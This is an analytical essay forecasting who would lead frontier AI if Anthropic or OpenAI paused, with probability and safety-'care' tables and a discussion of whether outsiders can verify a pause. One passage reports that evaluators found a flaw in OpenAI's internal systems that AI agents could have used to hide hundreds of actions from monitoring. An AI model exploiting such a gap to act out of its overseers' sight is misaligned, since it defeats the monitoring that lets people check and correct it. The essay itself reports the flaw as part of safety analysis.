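A commenter on StanislavKrym's post argues that Anthropic could slow down without falling behind because OpenAI lost about as much time to its safety problems this autumn. The known figures only partly support this. OpenAI's August and September pauses totaled three to four weeks and affected reinforcement learning and internal use more than pretraining. If the two delays roughly canceled out, OpenAI and Anthropic would keep their order and Google would gain on both.

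Anthropic hadn't promised to pace itself alone. Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 in October that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators but that the rest of its pacing programme depended on the whole industry. The delay doesn't contradict that, because the filing presented it as a security measure, although Amodei's November essay described the same delay under the heading of pacing the frontier. On the day the essay appeared, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called for limits on superintelligence but set no threshold or timetable, so their statement doesn't amount to matching the delay.

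Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. As Tech Trenches points out, the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at that day's close, which forces some funds to buy, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the essay. Anthropic had also disclosed the delay in its S-1 a month earlier.

### Can outsiders verify a pause?

The Tech Trenches complaint that outsiders have only Anthropic's word for the delay applies to how the delay ends, because Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough for training to start. It also applies to the company's 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, because safety research is exempt, Anthropic decides what counts as safety research, and it has announced no log that outsiders could inspect.

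Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post raises the possibility that Anthropic had just finished pretraining one generation and was about to use its chips for the later stages anyway. The delay would then be real but set Anthropic back much less than six weeks, and a true statement about dates would give a false impression of sacrifice.

Some evidence suggests that Anthropic did delay. The company disclosed the delay in a prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk, and this persuades even the Tech Trenches author that Anthropic moved something. Many employees would also know if the delay were made up, and one of them might well speak out. The evidence is much weaker on how long the delay is, or what Anthropic would have done in November without it.

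The complaint applies equally to OpenAI, which resumed training on 1 October but didn't tell the public until 23 October. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another group that evaluates AI safety, had found flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they said they hadn't verified the fixes.

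Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) after the summer's partial pauses that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Both developers have promised to let in outside evaluators, who could check a pause quite easily. They would need to see the training schedule before the pause and, afterwards, a record of which jobs ran on which chips. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, so such an arrangement is feasible, but it left just before the delayed run was due to begin. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

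Whether outsiders can verify a pause matters for the replaceability argument as well as for trust. If they can't tell whether the leader has really stopped, rivals have no reason to slow down in return, and critics have no way to measure what was lost by pausing.

### How far the cases generalise

The lead changed hands quickly in 2026. OpenAI publicly matched Mythos in general ability within about three months. Three companies then released four leading models in the three weeks from 28 October to 18 November. If "soon" in the second premise means a few months, these cases support that premise for the top three developers.

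They support it less well as a claim about how rivals respond, because releases during such short pauses mostly show what rivals already had ready. There is no evidence in the record that a rival started a run earlier, bought more chips or cut its safety testing because OpenAI or Anthropic had stopped, though a company could have done all of these things without outsiders noticing.

It is also uncertain how many developers could take over. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies to hold first place in any of these episodes, and none of them held it alone for long. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers never came first overall, though Grok 4.7, Muse Wonder and Kimi K3.1 Pro all beat Carbon at knowledge work. That is only weak evidence that an outsider couldn't take over. Even if a developer outside the top three had a 60% chance of taking over after any given pause, there would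 still be about a 6% chance of no such takeover in three independent pauses (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4), and these episodes weren't independent, since the same few companies and models appear in all of them. The size of the gap in the rankings is a better reason to doubt that an outsider would take over within weeks.

The rivals also faced limits. The government was restricting OpenAI's releases in the summer, Anthropic had paused some of its own training, and Google's releases had been irregular for much of the year. Without these limits, rivals might have replaced a paused leader faster and taken more from it.

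A year-long halt would differ in kind from all of these cases. The longest, the Mythos hold, lasted four months, and Anthropic kept training throughout. The pauses in training lasted weeks, and OpenAI and Anthropic kept selling their existing models, paying their staff and using most of their chips. Both stayed near the top, but neither paused long enough for a rival to plan around its absence. A developer that stopped for a year could lose staff and run down its savings, and its rivals could build a whole new generation of models knowing that it was absent.

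## A worked forecast for December 2026

In early December 2026, outsiders can't say for certain which developer leads. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored within four points of one another on the Artificial Analysis index in November, and Anthropic was ahead only at its model's highest effort setting.

Individual tests also produce different leaders. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reported that it scored 69.9% on a hard coding test, against 65.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 61.2% for Google's Carbon. Carbon led a test of business processes. On a test of scientific work in a terminal, Mythos 5.2, which is Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards, scored 74.6% against 68.1% for GPT-6 Astra. Eight days later OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by nine points on that test, which would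 put it near 77% and back ahead of Mythos. But a September comparison had GPT-6 Astra at 64.6%, and adding nine points to that would put GPT-6.2 Astra just below Mythos.

Unreleased models make the forecast less certain. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* says that the public Mythos 5.2 is a variant of Model 3 and that Anthropic uses Model 4 internally. Anthropic's best model is therefore probably unreleased. No outside group has published a similar inspection of OpenAI. In Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI calls GPT-6.2 Astra its first "externally released" model to reach its High threshold for AI self-improvement, which leaves open whether an internal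 model reached it earlier.

Anthropic might reasonably be given a 45% chance of being the leader, OpenAI 40% and Google 15%. The forecast below therefore covers two cases, one in which Anthropic is the leader that pauses and one in which OpenAI is. For each case, it considers a four-month release hold, a six-week training pause and a twelve-month full halt, all starting now.

### Estimating the leader's chance

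The calculation starts with the chance that the leader would still be in front without a pause. The company in first place on the ECI changed nine times in the 28 months to June 2026, or about 0.32 times a month. If k companies are in contention and each is equally likely to take the lead next, the chance that today's leader is in front t months from now is:

1/k + (1 − 1/k) × e^(−0.32 × t × k/(k − 1))

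With two or three contenders, the formula gives about 70% after six weeks, 43–54% after four months and 34–50% after a year. I round the last two to 50% and 40%. The formula counts every change of leader on a public index, however small the margin, so it probably understates how stable the lead is.

A pause then changes these figures by different amounts.

**The forecast under a release hold is 50%, the same as without a pause.** The leader would keep training models and using its best one internally. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's staff reported being about 12 times as productive with their most capable internal model as without AI, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Those figures come from informal polls and interviews and are probably too high, but Anthropic's researchers could still use that model during a hold.

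**For a training pause, the forecast is 45% for Anthropic and 40% for OpenAI.** Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in November was zero to six weeks, no longer than the pause. If OpenAI leads, it must be because of unreleased models, and its margin is harder to estimate.

**Full halt: 2%.** After a year without training, the leader would still be in front only if nearly everyone else had stopped too.

### Dividing the rest among the rivals

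The remaining probability is split among the rivals using the earlier mix of current ranking and share of compute. The weight on compute is 0.05 for a six-week pause, 0.15 for four months and 0.5 for a year. In six of the nine past changes of leader, the runner-up took over. So if Anthropic pauses, the chances based on ranking alone are 62% for OpenAI, 35% for Google, 2% for Meta and 1% for xAI. If OpenAI pauses, they are 68% for Anthropic and 29% for Google, because Google trails Anthropic by more than it trails OpenAI.

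The compute shares come from Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025. I count Meta's and xAI's chips at half weight because both companies have got less out of them. For the year-long halt, I set aside 4% for Chinese developers and 2% for the leader. For example, OpenAI's chance after a year-long halt by Anthropic is (0.5 × 62% + 0.5 × 42%) × 0.94, or about 49%.

All the probabilities in the table are illustrative judgements. The formulas make them consistent with one another but don't make the inputs any more certain.

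| Who pauses, and how | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI | Chinese developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, release hold, 4 months | 50% | 29% | 18% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Anthropic, training pause, 6 weeks | 45% | 34% | 19% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Anthropic, full halt, 12 months | 2% | 49% | 34% | 7% | 4% | 4% |
| OpenAI, release hold, 4 months | 31% | 50% | 16% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| OpenAI, training pause, 6 weeks | 40% | 40% | 18% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
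| OpenAI, full halt, 12 months | 48% | 2% | 34% | 7% | 5% | 4% |

Each figure is a developer's chance of having the most capable model when the pause ends, whether or not it has released that model. Zero means a chance of less than half a per cent.

OpenAI and Anthropic are each other's most likely successors because the gap between them is the smallest, and each has enough chips and experienced staff to take advantage of a rival's pause. They may also gain from each other's ideas. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report by saying that publishing the evidence would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster" (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). If Anthropic halted completely, researchers who left would take some of that knowledge with them.

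Google gets about a third of the probability in the year-long rows. It was two weeks to two months behind Fable 5.2 in November, and DeepMind used nearly as much compute as OpenAI at the end of 2025. Google also briefly topped the Artificial Analysis index with Carbon, so it has the staff to train a leading model.

Meta and xAI were five or six months behind in August, so they are very unlikely to take the lead during a shorter pause. A year-long pause would give them time to use the chips they already have, and Meta has shown that it can narrow the gap by hiring. xAI has fewer chips and rents many of them out.

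Chinese developers trail by roughly seven to nine months, and copying the American companies that didn't pause wouldn't put them ahead. OpenAI says it strengthened its protections against distillation with GPT-6.2, which makes copying harder. The 4% covers less likely ways to take the lead, such as stealing model weights or a national project that concentrates China's chips in one company.

### The care scores

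The calculation also needs a measure of how careful each developer is, and I use the latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) only as an input for this. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published this edition in July and still listed it as the newest on 2 December. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. The grades run from F (0) to A+ (4.3), and I convert them to the 0–100 scale by dividing by 4.3 and multiplying by 100.

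| Developer | Index score | Care, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 62 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 53 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 47 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 31 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 0.88 | 20 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | 20 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 15 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | 11 |
| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | 8 |

For "Chinese developers" I use 17, the average of the three that the index covers. The average leaves out Moonshot, whose Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index.

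The scores rest on evidence that stops at 3 June, before that summer's hacking incidents and before OpenAI's pauses. Much of it comes from the companies themselves, and the Future of Life Institute concedes that it can't easily tell poor transparency from poor practice. The five companies that answered its survey took the top five places. They may be the most careful, but some of their advantage could come from being more willing to answer questions.

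Sneha Revanur, one of the seven reviewers, founded Encode, whose strategy chief, Nathan Calvin, criticised Anthropic in October. Anthropic still came first, so there is no sign that this connection hurt its grade.

### Delay, successors and loss of care

The table below applies the earlier formulas. The effective number of successors and the care of the replacement both assume that the leader has lost the frontier. The last column allows for the chance that it would have lost the frontier anyway:

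loss caused by the pause = (leader's chance without a pause − its chance with one) × loss of care if replaced

| Who pauses, and how | Delay to the frontier | Effective successors | Care of the replacement | Loss if replaced | Loss caused by the pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, release hold | None | 2.1 | 49.2 | 12.8 | 0 |
| Anthropic, training pause | 0–6 weeks | 2.0 | 49.8 | 12.2 | 3.0 |
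| Anthropic, full halt | 0–6 weeks | 2.6 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 6.0 |
| OpenAI, release hold | None | 2.0 | 55.0 | −2.0 | 0 |
| OpenAI, training pause | About none | 1.9 | 56.2 | −3.2 | −1.0 |
| OpenAI, full halt | About none | 2.7 | 50.3 | 2.7 | 1.0 |

The loss is negative in OpenAI's shorter pauses because Anthropic, the likeliest successor, has a higher score.

If Anthropic pauses alone, a year-long halt delays the frontier no more than a six-week one, because OpenAI catches up within six weeks either way. The year-long halt also sacrifices twice as much care. On these numbers, Anthropic has little reason to halt alone for long unless it expects the halt to change what other companies or governments do.

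Judging by the November scores, if Anthropic held back its next model, the public would wait at most about six weeks longer for an equally good one from OpenAI.

These delays also depend on how fast the field is moving. METR estimates that Anthropic is moving at about 1.9 times its earlier pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Google's three-point gap on the ECI in October was worth 78 days at the old pace. If Google was speeding up too, the gap would be worth 56 days at 1.4 times that pace and 41 days at 1.9 times. A forecaster who kept using the old rate would therefore overestimate every lag.

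The plain average of rivals implies much larger losses than the weighted average. Anthropic's eight rivals in the index average 25.6, which implies a loss of 36 points however long the pause lasts, compared with a weighted loss of 12 to 16. For OpenAI, the plain average implies a loss of 26 points, while the weighted figure ranges from a gain of 3 to a loss of 3. Most of the difference comes from Mistral, DeepSeek, xAI and the other low-scoring companies, which have little or no chance of taking over.

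If the worry is that humans might lose control of AI, the most relevant part of the index is its section on existential safety. Anthropic and OpenAI both got a D+ in that section, Google DeepMind got a D, and every other company failed. If we use only those grades, the loss if Anthropic is replaced after a six-week pause falls from 12.2 points to 3.5.

SaferAI, a research non-profit, ranks companies' published safety frameworks. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports on a tracker that rates how models behave as autonomous agents, and on which open-weight models did worst. Scores for behaviour might suit this forecast better than scores for company practices, but a company with a well-behaved model might not stop if its next one behaved badly.

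### Changing the assumptions

The next table shows how the loss caused by the pause changes when Anthropic is the leader and one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | Six-week training pause | Twelve-month halt |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Unreleased models put Anthropic a month further ahead | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| Google gets all of Anthropic's chips | 3.0 | 5.8 |
| OpenAI stops too | 0.4 | 11.7 |
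| Anthropic's and OpenAI's care scores change places | −0.6 | 0.8 |

**Unreleased models.** If Model 4 puts Anthropic a month further ahead than the public scores suggest, its lead is four to ten weeks. I would then raise its chance of still leading after a six-week pause from 45% to 60%. The pause would also delay the frontier longer, by four to six weeks. A year-long pause would delay the frontier by up to ten weeks, but the extra month would hardly affect who leads.

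The correction could go the other way. If OpenAI has the stronger unreleased model, Anthropic may not be the leader. Estimates based only on public models also miss some of the acceleration. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimate of the company's pace from about 1.7 times the old rate to about 1.9 times.

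Anthropic's chips could hardly pass to Google in a six-week pause. If they did so during a year-long halt, Google's chance of leading would rise from 34% to 41%, and OpenAI's would fall from 49% to 45%. The expected carefulness of the new leader would barely change, because Google would also take some probability from Meta and xAI, which score much lower on care.

If OpenAI matched a six-week pause, only Google would be close enough to pass Anthropic. I put Google's chance of doing so at 22% and Anthropic's chance of staying in front at 76%. The pause would then delay the frontier by two to six weeks with almost no loss of care. Of all the cases here, this one loses the least care per month of delay.

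If Anthropic and OpenAI both halted for a year, Google would have a 72% chance of leading at the end, Meta 11%, Chinese developers 8% and xAI 7%, and the expected care of the replacement would fall to 40.5. The frontier would arrive up to two months later, compared with up to six weeks if Anthropic halted alone. At the middle of each range, expected care falls by roughly nine points per month of delay if Anthropic halts alone and ten if OpenAI joins it. Unless Google joins as well, the joint halt mostly adds more delay and more loss of care at about the same rate.

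OpenAI might not match a pause. The Future of Life Institute found that the leading companies supported pausing only if others in several countries stopped at the same time, and no company had committed to go first.

**The care scores may be wrong.** If the reviewers' scores for Anthropic and OpenAI should be swapped, a six-week pause by Anthropic would slightly raise the expected care of the frontier, and a year-long halt would lower it by less than one point. A smaller error would be enough to remove the loss in the six-week case. If Anthropic's true score were 2.14 (a C) instead of 2.66 (a C+), it would be no more careful than its expected replacement.

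Only changing the care scores reverses the forecast that Anthropic's pause would leave the frontier less careful. Having OpenAI join the halt moves the numbers by about as much, but the frontier still ends up less careful. The care scores also have the weakest evidence of any input, so a company that claims a pause would be dangerous is relying mainly on its own judgement that it is more careful than its closest rival.

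### Common errors

Most mistakes in forecasts like this one leave a mark on the final table.

- Averaging all the rivals gives the same loss of care for a six-week pause as for a year-long one. Here it gives 36 points for every pause by Anthropic.
- Using today's ranking for a year-long pause makes the twelve-month row look like the six-week row, with Meta still at 1% or 2%. Artificial Analysis ranked Google seventh among developers on 4 September, behind Meta, SpaceXAI, Moonshot and Z.ai. By 18 November it had the third-best model.
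- Counting a parent company's chips as its laboratory's makes Google the favourite after a long halt. If the calculation used all of Google's and Meta's chips, Google would have a 45% chance of leading after a year without Anthropic, and OpenAI would have 39%.
- Ignoring unreleased models makes the leader seem to lose the frontier as soon as it holds back a release. In the release-hold rows, its chance would fall from 50% to almost nothing, even though it was still training.
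- Assuming that rivals never respond leaves the table with no row in which a second developer slows down. The only possible effect of a pause is then to let someone else take over.

### When to revise the table

Anthropic's next release will be the best check on its lead. If it beats the best OpenAI model by more than three points on the Artificial Analysis index, with both at the same effort setting, then Anthropic was more than six weeks ahead, and the 45% estimate of its chance of keeping the lead through a six-week pause is too low. If OpenAI releases a better model first, the OpenAI rows apply instead.

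If SpaceX ended its contract with Anthropic in 2027 and gave the chips to xAI, xAI's chances of taking over the frontier over a year would rise. Each percentage point of probability that moves from OpenAI to xAI lowers the expected care of the replacement by about 0.4.

A new edition of the safety index could matter more than any new model. If nothing else changed, a six-week pause by Anthropic would no longer cause a loss if Anthropic's score fell to about 2.1 or OpenAI's rose to about 3.1.

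Evidence about how rivals respond would be the most useful and the hardest to get. If OpenAI or Google delayed a training run and cited Anthropic's pause as the reason, the row in which OpenAI also stops would be closer to the truth. If either started a run earlier than planned, Anthropic's chance of keeping the lead would be lower than the table shows.
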